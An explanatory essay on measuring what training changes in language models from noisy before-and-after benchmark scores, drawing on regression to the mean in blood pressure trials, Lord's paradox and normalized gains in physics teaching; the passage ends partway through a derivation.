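# Measuring what training changed in a model when benchmark scores are noisy

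## What before-and-after scores measure and where their errors come from

Developers usually find out what training did to a language model by comparing its benchmark scores before and after. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run the model on it, train the model, run it again and subtract the old score from the new one. Doctors use the same method to judge drugs, as do teachers to judge courses, and both ran into its difficulties long before language models existed.

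Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, and it answers 63 correctly. We can't tell from the two scores alone whether the training taught the model something that would help with any question of this kind, helped only with these 100 questions, or did nothing useful and the model was slightly luckier the second time.

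### Scores, errors and gains

The *unit* is whatever is scored before and after. Here it is a model, but it could also be a student, a patient, one subject within a benchmark or a single question. The *baseline* is the score before training, which is 60 in the example. A unit's *true score* is the average it would get over endless repetitions of the same test, and the *measurement error* is the observed score minus the true score. If the model's true score is 58, its baseline of 60 has an error of +2.

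A single question's true score is its *solve rate*, the share of repeated attempts that the model gets right. A question with a solve rate of 0.7 scores either 0 or 1 on any one attempt, so its measurement error is either −0.7 or +0.3.

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in a group's observed scores that comes from true scores, so it depends on the group being measured. It lies between 0 and 1. If the true scores of twenty models have a variance of 75 and measurement error adds 25, the reliability is 75/100, or 0.75. If twenty nearly identical models take the same benchmark and their true scores have a variance of only 5, the reliability drops to 5/30, or about 0.17. A test that separates strong models from weak ones can therefore be nearly useless for separating a model from a slightly retrained copy.

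The *raw gain* is the score after minus the score before, here 3 points. The *normalized gain* divides this by the largest gain that was possible from the baseline: 3/(100 − 60) = 0.075. A model that climbs from 90 to 93 has the same raw gain and a normalized gain of 0.3. (For a group of units there are two ways to average normalized gains, and they can disagree.)

### Where the error in a benchmark score comes from

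The most familiar error comes from the finite number of questions. For a share *p* of right answers on *n* independent questions, the binomial standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which for 60% on 100 questions is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side covers the long-run value about 95% of the time, so a score of 60 is compatible with anything from roughly 50 to 70. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

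Error bars of this kind were still rare in reports on language models when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for them. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and splits the score on question *i* into two parts, s = x + ε, where *x* is the solve rate and ε is the luck of the attempt. The variance of the average score is then

(Var(x) + E[σ²])/n

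where Var(x) reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty and E[σ²] is the average variance due to luck in answering. If solve rates range evenly from 0 to 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6, so luck in answering makes up two thirds of the total. Answering each question twice and averaging cuts the total variance by a third, and four answers cut it by half.

The binomial formula can give far too small a standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. Accounting for this grouping, Miller computed a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, while the simple formula gives 0.44.

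Whether the choice of questions counts as a source of error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Repeating a test reuses its questions, so an unluckily hard selection is part of the true score on that test. The selection becomes a source of error when the score is used to estimate ability in arithmetic or programming in general. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the exception of a driving test with published questions, where the learner needs to know only those questions, but few benchmarks are like this.

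Luck in answering arises because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and normally picks each at random, according to probabilities it has computed. On long tasks, a small early difference can lead to a different solution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of twelve set-ups. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one set-up, the model Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who happened to get the lowest score before training and the highest after it would report a five-point gain even if the training had no effect.

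Scores can vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting that removes the randomness from the choice of tokens by making the model take the most probable one every time. At this setting, Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with the same tools. Rounding is part of the cause. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can change with the *batch*, the group of requests that a chip processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the last digits can determine which one the model picks, and all later text depends on that choice. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied batch size and hardware and found a standard deviation of 9.15 points for one small reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics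 contest of 30 questions, against 1.04 on the larger MATH500. Temperature zero can also change what is being measured. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when they turned the randomness off.

Scores also depend on the wording and layout of the prompt. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, stray spaces and paraphrases to well-known benchmarks without changing the right answers. Average scores fell by up to about 21%, and a single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. They attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to the prompt. This is an upper limit because they ran each version once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation in the answers. The reported drops also use the worst version in each group of changes, so they overstate the effect of a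 typical rewording. When a second model judges the answers, the choice of judge and its instructions adds more error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignore this error were 53 to 70% smaller than corrected ones in tests of safety and ideology.

Some differences in set-up shift every run's score in the same direction, so averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) kept the model and the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 fixed and changed only the computing resources. Success rates were 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. If a model were tested with tight memory limits before training and loose ones after, the difference would look like a gain from training.

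Training is another source of error. Its *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as starting values and the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The original model scored 77.2 on their 1,000 questions, and the three copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Depending on the seed, someone who trained only one copy could have concluded that fine-tuning was almost harmless or that it lowered the score by more than eight points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a difference of 3.2 points between two recipes would take about 40 trained copies of each, although that figure is rough because it rests on a standard deviation from only three runs.

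Changing the training seed changes the model itself, so the copy that scored 68.7 may really be worse at the test, and its lower score is not necessarily measurement error. The seed matters when a single model is used as evidence about the recipe that produced it. Even then, the direction of an effect may be the same across seeds when its size is not. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), every fine-tuned model was more harmful than its original, but one small model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

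### Noise between checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and which one they score is partly a matter of chance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this choice matters on 30 benchmarks, using 465 models of 14 sizes. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points. Yet neighbouring checkpoints so late in training should differ little in ability.

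They define noise as the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores divided by the mean of those scores. For a model that averages 50%, noise of 2% therefore means a standard deviation of one percentage point. The table gives some of their noise values for the OLMo 2 models.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
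| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 25.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

Small models score low on arithmetic and programming, so dividing by the mean inflates the figures on the left. Even so, a change that would be unusual on HellaSwag is common on MBPP.

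Checkpoint noise can be measured without further training because the copies already exist. To test whether it can stand in for kinds of noise that take more compute to measure, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Across benchmarks, the noise of the last checkpoints correlated with the noise from starting values (R² = 0.82), from data order (0.86) and from checkpoint to checkpoint over the whole run (0.95), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. So a benchmark that is noisy in one respect tends to be noisy in the others. The noises may still differ in size, and the last checkpoints of one run would not reveal the risk of an occasional collapse like the one in the Greek experiment.

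A benchmark with low noise is of little use if all models score alike on it. *Signal and Noise* therefore compares noise with signal, defined as the gap between the best and the worst model divided by the mean score. The ratio of signal to noise was a good predictor of whether small models trained on different data rank in the same order as large models trained on the same data (R² = 0.626), while neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both small and large models raised the share of pairs in the right order from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks. More questions did not guarantee less noise, since a 300-question subset of ARC-Easy had less checkpoint noise than a machine-written benchmark of about 30,000 questions. Choosing questions to suit the model's level can do more. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman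 and colleagues, 2025) reports steadier training curves on the knowledge test MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions.

### Which errors cancel

Subtracting one score from the other removes any error that affects both equally. If the 100 questions happen to be 5 points harder than the pool they came from, the model scores 55 before training and 58 after, instead of 60 and 63, but the raw gain is still 3 points. (The normalized gain falls from 0.075 to 3/45, or about 0.067.) Errors from the answer key, prompt layout and hardware limits also cancel if the developers keep these fixed and training doesn't change how the model responds to them. But training can change these responses. The three Greek copies left out the requested final answer line in 10%, 41% and 3% of cases, so the same marking rule affected them very differently.

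These are *shared* errors. Chance variation in the model's answers and rounding that varies with the batch are *redrawn* errors. They occur independently in each run, so their variances add when one score is subtracted from the other. The training seed and the choice of final checkpoint usually affect only the later score, so subtracting the baseline doesn't cancel their effects. If the developers use new questions for the second test, the choice of questions also becomes a redrawn error.

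An analyst who treats the two scores as independent gives up the benefit of sharing. For 60 and 63 out of 100, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.9² + 4.8²), or 6.9 points. A paired comparison subtracts question by question and works from those differences, whose variance is

Var(after − before) = Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 Cov(after, before)

The covariance is large when both versions tend to miss the same questions, as a model and its fine-tuned copy generally do. Suppose 10 questions went from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 83 stayed the same. The gain is 3 points, with a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95% interval from about −5 to +11. If only 4 questions had gone from wrong to right and 1 from right to wrong, the gain would still be 3 points, but the standard error would be 2.2.

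Pairing works best when each model answers every question several times and the scores are averaged. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, which has 164 questions, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test in an unpaired comparison. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because pairing removes most of the error from question choice, and what remains usually comes mostly from random variation in the answers. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from question choice was about a sixth of that from answering. Before-and-after comparisons of one model are similar.

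Miller calculates that an evaluation needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain. This assumes that both models answer the same questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between them and no randomness in their answers. If each model instead gives one sampled answer per question, and solve rates are evenly spread, the same formula gives nearly 3,900 questions. An analyst comparing more than two models must also allow for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to that case and applies it to six models on 1,497 shared questions.

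### Regression to the mean

Error that is redrawn on each test also causes *regression to the mean*, in which units picked for an extreme first score tend to score closer to the average on the next test.

Suppose a model always solves 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, never solves 200, and solves each of the other 400 half the time. On a first run it gets about 600 right. Its 400 failures are the 200 questions it never solves and 200 on which it was unlucky. If the same model is run again without any training, it solves about 100 of the 400 questions it failed, so the score on those rises from 0% to 25%. It also fails about 100 of the 600 it had solved, so the score on those falls from 100% to 83%. The total is about 600 both times. A developer who had trained the model between the runs and looked only at the earlier failures would see a 25-point gain that the training did not cause.

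If the model gave the same answer to each question every time, the 400 failures would stay failures and the apparent gain would be zero, however unfair the questions were. A low score can recover only if the error differs the second time, because an error shared by both tests keeps the score low.

The same thing happens with whole models, or with subjects within a benchmark. Those with the lowest baselines are more likely to have scored low partly by chance. Each point a baseline loses to chance adds a point to the raw gain, so gains and baselines can be negatively correlated even when training has changed nothing.

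## Blood pressure drugs: does the change depend on the starting value?

Doctors saw this negative correlation in trials of drugs for high blood pressure, which measured each patient's pressure before and after some weeks of treatment. In many trials, the patients who started with the highest pressure also had the largest falls, and researchers concluded that the drugs were most potent in people with very high pressure. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1985 article in *The Lancet* by Gill and colleagues, in which the association disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

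Readings from the same patient differ, partly because the instrument is imprecise and partly because blood pressure varies from hour to hour. Both count as measurement error here.

### How error in the baseline creates the pattern

Let *x* be the baseline and *y* the reading after treatment. If *T* is the true score at the start, *C* the true change, and e₁ and e₂ the two measurement errors, then

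x = T + e₁

y = T + C + e₂

y − x = C + e₂ − e₁

The error e₁ raises the baseline and lowers the change by the same amount. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, and each has variance d², the covariance of change with baseline is

Cov(y − x, x) = Cov(C, T) − d²

When nobody truly changes, or everyone changes by the same amount, Cov(C, T) is zero and only −d² remains. Dividing by the variance of the baseline gives the slope of a line fitted to change against baseline. Measurement error makes up a share 1 − r of that variance, where *r* is the reliability, so

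slope = −(1 − r)

For the correlation, we also need the variance of the change. This is 2d², because both errors contribute to it, and the result is

correlation = −√((1 − r)/2)

At a reliability of 0.8, the slope is −0.2 and the correlation is −0.32. A correlation of that size is statistically significant by the usual test with about 40 patients.

*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) uses realistic figures for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. The mean is 141 mmHg, and the standard deviation is 13.6 for true scores and 9.1 for measurement error. The reliability is therefore 0.69, and the slope of change against starting value is −0.31. If a drug lowered every patient's true pressure by exactly 20 mmHg, readings would fall by an average of 26 in patients who first measured 161, but by only 14 in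 those who first measured 121. The drug would look nearly twice as effective in the first group.

The formula also fits the earlier example of a model that answers 1,000 questions twice with no training in between. The solve rates have a variance of 0.14 and luck adds 0.10, so 1 − r is 0.10/0.24, or 0.42. The model's score rose by 25 points on the questions it had failed the first time and fell by 17 points on those it had solved, a difference of 42 points.

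### Mathematical coupling and regression to the mean

Researchers often confuse two effects here. One is mathematical coupling. The change is *y* minus *x*, so the baseline *x* appears on both sides of the comparison, and the slope of change on baseline is always 1 less than the slope of *y* on *x*. If the two readings are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the slope is −1 and the correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71, even when the measurements are perfect. Tennant, Arnold and colleagues credit this result to Oldham (1962) in *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2021).

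Regression to the mean, by contrast, does not depend on subtraction. Plotting the second reading against the first removes the coupling, but the slope is still 0.69 instead of 1 when nobody truly changes. Fontanari and Santos attribute coupling to how researchers calculate change, and regression to the mean to how well they measure.

Some biologists guard against coupling by shuffling the second readings at random among the animals and checking whether the real correlation between starting value and change differs clearly from the shuffled ones. This tests whether the two readings are unrelated, not whether the treatment acted equally on all animals. For a well-measured trait, unrelated readings would mean a very large effect, because an animal's starting value would not affect where it ended up.

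A simple remedy is to measure everyone twice before treatment, calculate the change from one reading and use the other as the baseline. The change and the baseline then share no error, so the −d² disappears. Chiolero and colleagues point out that the slope will still be too close to zero, because the baseline reading has its own error, and that readings taken close together may share some error. With a language model, the extra baseline requires only one more run of the benchmark.

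### Oldham's method

Oldham's own solution was to correlate the change with the average of the two readings instead of with the baseline. The covariance is then

Cov(y − x, (x + y)/2) = (Var(y) − Var(x))/2

The terms that contain both *x* and *y* cancel, and so does the error variance if it is the same in both readings. The correlation is zero exactly when the two variances are equal, so this tests whether the readings have become more or less spread out. The reasoning is that a drug that lowers high pressures more than low ones will bring patients closer together.

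*An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, from the statistics notes of the MRC CBU in Cambridge, gives a small demonstration using ten pairs of unrelated random numbers with equal variances. The correlation between the first number and the fall from first to second was 0.60, while Oldham's correlation was 0.16.

The pattern in blood pressure trials sometimes remained under Oldham's method. Sumner, Meredith and colleagues (1988), in *Initial blood pressure as a predictor of the response to antihypertensive therapy*, studied 255 people with normal or high pressure who took a placebo or one of five types of drug. Baseline and change correlated significantly in all six groups. Oldham's method shrank every correlation, but five of the six remained significant, so at least four of the drug types still showed the pattern. However, they used each person's lowest pressure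 as the second score, which may not have the same error variance as a single reading. If the variances differ, the errors do not cancel exactly.

In 43 patients with high blood pressure, they could also relate the fall in pressure to the concentration of the drug. For all four drugs analysed this way, patients with higher initial pressure were more sensitive to the drug. The safest reading is that measurement error exaggerated the pattern in the early trials, and may have produced all of it in some of them, but that some drugs probably do lower pressure more in patients who start higher.

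Oldham's method can also mislead, because the spread of readings can change for reasons unrelated to the baseline. Suppose patients' responses to the drug vary with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, unrelated to their starting pressure. The second readings will be more spread out than the first. With the blood pressure figures above, Oldham's correlation is then +0.19, as if the drug worked less well at high pressures. The same variation could hide the effect of a drug that really did work better at high pressures. If the drug took off an extra 3.2 mmHg for every 10 mmHg of true starting pressure, this would narrow the spread as much as the varied responses widened it, and the correlation would be zero.

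### Blomqvist's method

Blomqvist's method, published in 1977, works from the slope. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the baseline gives

observed slope = r × true slope − (1 − r)

and solving for the true slope gives

true slope = (observed slope + 1 − r)/r

Here the true slope is the extra true change that goes with each extra unit of true baseline. If a trial finds a slope of −0.42 and the reliability is 0.69, the true slope is (−0.42 + 0.31)/0.69, or −0.16.

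The estimated true slope depends heavily on the reliability. At 0.8 the same trial would imply a true slope of about −0.28, and at 0.58 it would imply no relationship. Researchers can't estimate the reliability from one reading before treatment and one after, so they need repeated readings over a short period or a figure from another study.

Chiolero and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data for children's body mass index from age 5 to 10. In their main scenario, the true correlation between starting value and growth was 0.6, so heavier children gained more. Over 1,000 simulated groups of 500 children, the uncorrected correlation was always too low, and Oldham's was wrong in most scenarios. Blomqvist's method was right on average when they supplied the correct error variance, but its correlations were too low when the value they supplied was too small. They add that Oldham's method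 estimates a different quantity, the correlation between change and the value halfway through the period.

### Why Tu and Gilthorpe reject the ranking

Tu and Gilthorpe argued in 2007 that Blomqvist's method is not superior, despite results like these. The method corrects only for measurement error. In their view, regression to the mean also arises because people truly differ in how they respond to treatment, which makes their true scores before and after treatment imperfectly correlated.

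Chiolero and colleagues tested the objection by doubling the variation in growth between children, and the method remained accurate. The algebra of Fontanari and Santos is consistent with this result, because the variance of individual responses cancels out of the formula for the slope. But both papers define the true slope as the relation between true baseline and true change, whatever caused it, so the dispute is about what should count as no effect.

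Untreated patients' true pressure may drift over several months while the spread of the whole group stays the same. If their true pressures at the beginning and end correlate at 0.85, people with high true pressure do tend to come down, and the true slope of change on starting pressure is −0.15. Blomqvist's method recovers this figure, while Oldham's correlation is zero because the spread has not changed. The −0.15 is needed for predicting a patient's future pressure, but it would mislead someone judging a drug, because the same drift would have happened without the drug. Tu and Gilthorpe therefore hold that the two methods suit different questions and that neither is better in general.

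An untreated control group helps here, because drift and measurement error affect it too. *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean in studies* (Beggs, Briscoe, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated its value on simulated weight-loss programmes. The simulation used 5,000 men whose body mass index before and after correlated at 0.85. When the programme worked equally well for everyone, change and baseline correlated at −0.27, which matches the value of −√((1 − r)/2) for r = 0.85, while Oldham's correlation was correctly zero.

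Real programmes recruit people who are overweight, so Beggs and colleagues next drew 500 men with a body mass index of 30 or more. Oldham's correlation rose to 0.38 and was significant in every simulation, even though the change still did not depend on the baseline. This happened because the cut-off reduced the standard deviation of the baselines to 2.4, while that of the second measurements was 3.3. When the change did depend on the baseline, the correlation was −0.39 in the full population but +0.13 in the selected men, which is the wrong sign. Comparing treated men with untreated men who had passed the same cut-off brought false positives back to about 5%, but the estimated size of the effect was still wrong. Trials of blood pressure drugs have the same problem because they also tend to recruit patients with a high first reading.

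Researchers still claim that blood pressure falls more in patients who start with higher values. *Novel approaches to define responders to interventional treatment in hypertension* makes this claim for renal denervation, a procedure that disables nerves to the kidneys. The slope among treated patients is weak evidence, because measurement error alone contributes −(1 − r) to it. The absence of the pattern in one trial's sham group, whose patients had an imitation of the procedure, is better evidence.

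### When a correction makes matters worse

Fontanari and Santos mainly criticize a third correction, which Berry and colleagues proposed in 1984 and which became popular in ecology. It needs no outside estimate of reliability because it uses the correlation *c* between the two readings, and it amounts to adding 1 − *c* to the observed slope. But the readings also correlate imperfectly when individuals truly respond differently, so the correction removes these real differences along with the error.

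In the blood pressure example, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg in patients' responses, the corrected slope is close to zero when the true slope is zero, as it should be. But when the true slope is −0.5, Fontanari and Santos's formulas give an uncorrected slope of −0.65 and a corrected one of −0.03. The correction nearly erases a large effect, and the uncorrected slope is much closer to the truth. As measurement error grows, the corrected slope approaches zero whatever the true slope is.

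They have a milder complaint about Blomqvist's method. In 1,000 simulated trials of 100 patients each, its estimates centred on the true slope but had about twice the variance of the uncorrected slopes, so a single estimate can be further from the truth than the uncorrected slope. With fewer than 50 patients, the method sometimes gave wildly wrong values. In their simulations with 100 patients, however, it was more accurate on average. When the true slope was zero, Blomqvist's estimates had a variance of 0.020 and no bias, so their mean squared error was also 0.020. The uncorrected slope had a variance of about 0.010 but a bias of 0.31, so its mean squared error was about 0.11. The claim that correction can be worse than none is well supported for Berry's method and for small samples, but not for Blomqvist's method in a trial of ordinary size with a known reliability.

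They recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with −(1 − r) instead of zero. In one simulated trial the slope was −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to −0.29. The interval includes −0.31, the slope that measurement error alone would produce, so the trial doesn't show that the drug works best at high pressures. Comparing the slope with zero would have suggested that it does, because the interval excludes zero. If the reliability is known exactly, the recommended test is equivalent to testing whether Blomqvist's slope is zero, only on a different scale.

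Two animal studies show how much the conclusion depends on the reliability of the measurements. Among 30 lizards, those that already tolerated heat well gained the least tolerance after a brief exposure to high temperature, with a slope of −0.87. Error alone could explain this if the reliability were 0.585 or lower, but not if it were as high as for blood pressure. Among 111 blue tits, telomeres (the protective caps on chromosomes) seemed to shorten faster in birds that started with longer ones. The slope of loss on initial length was 0.77 without correction, −0.01 with Berry's method and 0.52 with Blomqvist's. At the published reliability of 0.48, error alone would give a slope of 0.52, which is just inside the uncorrected slope's interval of 0.517 to 1.037. The study therefore provides no firm evidence on whether the loss depends on initial length.

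### The quarrel over gains

Psychologists were arguing about the problem long before the blood pressure trials. In 1924 Edward Thorndike described how chance errors in a first test distort its correlation with later gains, and Godfrey Thomson published a formula to correct for them the same year. Many adjusted versions of the gain followed. Cronbach and Furby reviewed them in *How We Should Measure "Change"* (1970) and concluded that researchers who ask about gains would usually do better "to frame their questions in other ways."

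Their main complaint was that raw gains depend systematically on measurement error. A school that picks its fastest learners by raw gain will favour pupils who were unlucky on the first test. Cronbach and Furby would instead look for pupils who did better than their earlier results predicted, though they thought luck would still be hard to rule out. To compare two teaching methods in a randomised experiment, they would analyse final scores, adjusted for the baseline.

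They also doubted that a test measures the same thing on both occasions. When people practise a new motor skill, those who reason well improve fastest at first because they understand the task sooner. Later they may gain less than others because they have already learned the part that reasoning helps with. A negative correlation between ability and gain can therefore be real, but whether the correlation is negative or positive can depend on when the researcher measures.

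Cronbach and Furby didn't object to measuring the average gain of a single group, for which the difference between the two means is the best available estimate. So their objections apply to claims about which questions or subjects improved most, but not to the statement that a model's score rose by 3 points.

Another common charge was that gains are unreliable. If both scores have the same variance and the same reliability *r*, and correlate with each other at *c*, the reliability of the gain is

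(r − c)/(1 − c)

With r = 0.8 and c = 0.7, the reliability of the gain is only 0.33, and two runs of a good test usually correlate strongly. Rogosa and Willett replied in 1983 with an algebraic argument and a worked example. Willett writes in Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* that they disputed the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. Under the formula, difference scores can be reliable when units truly change by different amounts, because *c* can then be low. With r still at 0.8 and c = 0.3, the reliability of the gain is 0.71.

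A gain can also be useful when its reliability is low. If a drug lowers everyone's pressure by exactly 20 mmHg, patients' true changes don't differ, so the reliability of the change is zero. With the error figures above, a trial of 100 patients would still measure the average fall with a standard error of 1.3 mmHg. Gu, Emons and Sijtsma's *Review of issues about classical change scores* traces several persistent objections to gains to confusing how much people change with how much their changes differ. Willett showed in 1989 that one or two extra rounds of measurement can make individual change much more reliable.

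Rogosa and Willett's defence of gain scores does not refute the covariance derivation. A gain can be reliable enough to rank units while its correlation with the baseline is still too negative, because the gain subtracts the baseline, including its error. Physics teachers later had the same problem when they correlated baselines with normalized gains.

### Lord's paradox

Measuring gains and adjusting for the baseline can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Frederic Lord published the best-known example in 1967, and *Lord's Paradox Revisited* (Pearl, 2016) reprints it. A university weighs its students in September and again in June to study the effects of its dining hall food. Lord gave no figures, so suppose the women average 60 kg and the men 75 kg both times. Individual students have gained or lost weight, but the distribution for each sex is the same in June as in September.

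A statistician who compares gains finds an average of zero for both sexes, and so no difference. A colleague adjusts for the baseline by comparing men and women who weighed the same in September. Suppose that within each sex, every extra kilogram in September goes with an extra 0.6 kg in June. Women who started at 67.5 kg were 7.5 kg above the women's average, so in June they weigh 60 + 0.6 × 7.5, or 64.5 kg. Men who started at 67.5 kg were 7.5 kg below the men's average, and in June they weigh 75 − 0.6 × 7.5, or 70.5 kg. These women lost 3 kg and these men gained 3 kg, so the adjusted difference is 6 kg. In general,

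adjusted difference = difference in gains + (1 − slope) × difference in baselines

which here is 0 + 0.4 × 15 = 6.

Pearl argues that both statisticians are right, but about different effects. Sex influences September weight, which influences June weight. Comparing gains measures the total effect of sex on weight gain, including the part that passes through September weight, while adjusting for September weight measures only the direct effect.

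Senn (2022), in *Lauding Lord*, thinks that sex confuses the matter and prefers a version with two dining halls and two diets, which changes the causal question. If heavier students tend to choose one hall, starting weight influences which diet they get, and Tennant and colleagues hold that adjusting for it is necessary. Comparing gains instead could even give the diet's effect the wrong sign. But if the diets had begun before the first weighing, they could have influenced starting weight, and adjusting for it would remove part of their effect.

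Lord was more pessimistic, believing that no statistical procedure could reliably adjust for preexisting differences between groups. Cronbach and Furby quoted him with approval. Pearl calls this view premature, because researchers can choose the right analysis once they have specified which effect they want. But his solution assumes that no unmeasured cause distorts the comparison, and Lord worried that one might.

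Measurement error makes the adjusted comparison harder to trust. The slope of 0.6 could come from real changes in weight, or from scales with a reliability of 0.6 and students whose true weight never changed. In the second case, error alone produces the whole 6 kg adjusted difference. Cronbach and Furby recommend moving each baseline towards its group's average, in proportion to the unreliability, before adjusting. Here this would raise the slope to 1 and reduce the adjusted difference to zero. They call the technique a palliative because it can't correct for other differences between the groups.

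Random assignment avoids most of this problem because it gives the groups the same baseline on average, so both analyses estimate the same effect. A developer who applies one training recipe to a weak model and another to a strong one faces the same choice as Lord's statisticians. Starting both recipes from copies of the same checkpoint removes the difference in baselines, so the developer no longer has to choose between the two analyses.

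## Physics courses: the average of gains and the gain of averages

A test score, unlike a blood pressure reading, has a maximum. A student who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one who starts at 20% can gain 80, so raw gains tend to be smaller for students who start high, even when the scores contain no error. Physics teachers allow for this by using the normalized gain, which is the raw gain divided by the largest gain possible. Psychologists had used this ratio in 1949 and the economist Frank Gery in 1972, but it became standard in physics teaching through Hake's *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998), a survey of 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students.

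### Hake's survey

The students took the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor, the Mechanics Diagnostic, at the start and end of a course. Both are multiple-choice tests of whether students understand Newton's mechanics. *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* (Hake, 2001) gives a similar question about a student who lifts a brick straight up at constant speed. The hand's force on the brick equals the brick's weight, but many students answer that it is greater because they believe that motion requires a net force.

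Starting in 1992, Hake asked teachers, in talks and by email, to send him their classes' scores. He counted a course as interactive if its teacher reported substantial use of activities in which students got immediate feedback through discussion with each other or an instructor. Traditional courses relied on lectures, step-by-step laboratory exercises and exams with routine problems. For each course, he calculated the normalized gain from the class averages.

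The 14 traditional courses had a mean normalized gain of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The 48 interactive courses had a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.14. All the traditional courses and seven of the interactive ones were below 0.30, and the best course reached 0.69.

Hake preferred the normalized gain because the classes started from very different levels, with average baselines between 18% and 71%. Across the 62 courses, the baseline correlated at +0.55 with the final score, −0.49 with the raw gain, and only +0.02 with the normalized gain. Regression to the mean can explain little of the negative correlation, because Hake estimated the random error in a class's average baseline at about 2 points, which is small compared with the differences between classes. Most of the correlation probably arises because classes with higher baselines had less room to improve.

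Teachers volunteered their results, and Hake acknowledged that this favours courses that went well. He therefore asked whether interactive teaching *can* do much better than traditional teaching, rather than how well it does on average. Students also weren't assigned to courses at random. But five institutions taught both kinds of course, and their interactive courses were ahead by 0.23 to 0.33.

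The economist William Becker objected that a class of 20 counted as much as a class of 200, and that students who dropped out could distort the averages. In a 2001 reply, Hake weighted courses by enrolment and got average gains of 0.24 for traditional teaching and 0.49 for interactive teaching. Using only courses that had included the same students in both test averages, he got 0.24 and 0.50. Neither calculation can correct for courses whose teachers submitted no results.

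### How the two averages are related

A teacher who has every student's scores can calculate each student's normalized gain and average them. This is the average of gains, while Hake's figure for each course is the gain of averages. Hake compares the two in *Two Ways to Calculate the Normalized Gain for a Course* (2006), using a class of two students. One goes from 75 to 95 and the other from 0 to 50. Their normalized gains are 0.8 and 0.5, so the average of gains is 0.65. Together they gained 70 of a possible 125 points, so the gain of averages is 0.56.

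To see why the results differ, let *x* be a unit's baseline and *y* its later score, both as shares of the maximum, and let g = (y − x)/(1 − x) be its normalized gain. Its raw gain is then (1 − x)g, and adding up over all units gives

gain of averages = Σ(y − x)/Σ(1 − x) = Σ(1 − x)g/Σ(1 − x)

So the gain of averages is also a mean of the individual normalized gains, but it weights each student by their room to improve. The student who started at 0 gets four times the weight of the one who started at 75, whereas the average of gains weights them equally.

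The size of the difference follows from the definition of covariance. The mean of (1 − x)g is the mean of *g* minus the mean of *xg*, and the mean of *xg* is Cov(g, x) plus the product of the two means. Substituting this and dividing by the mean room gives

average of gains − gain of averages = Cov(g, x)/(1 − mean of x)

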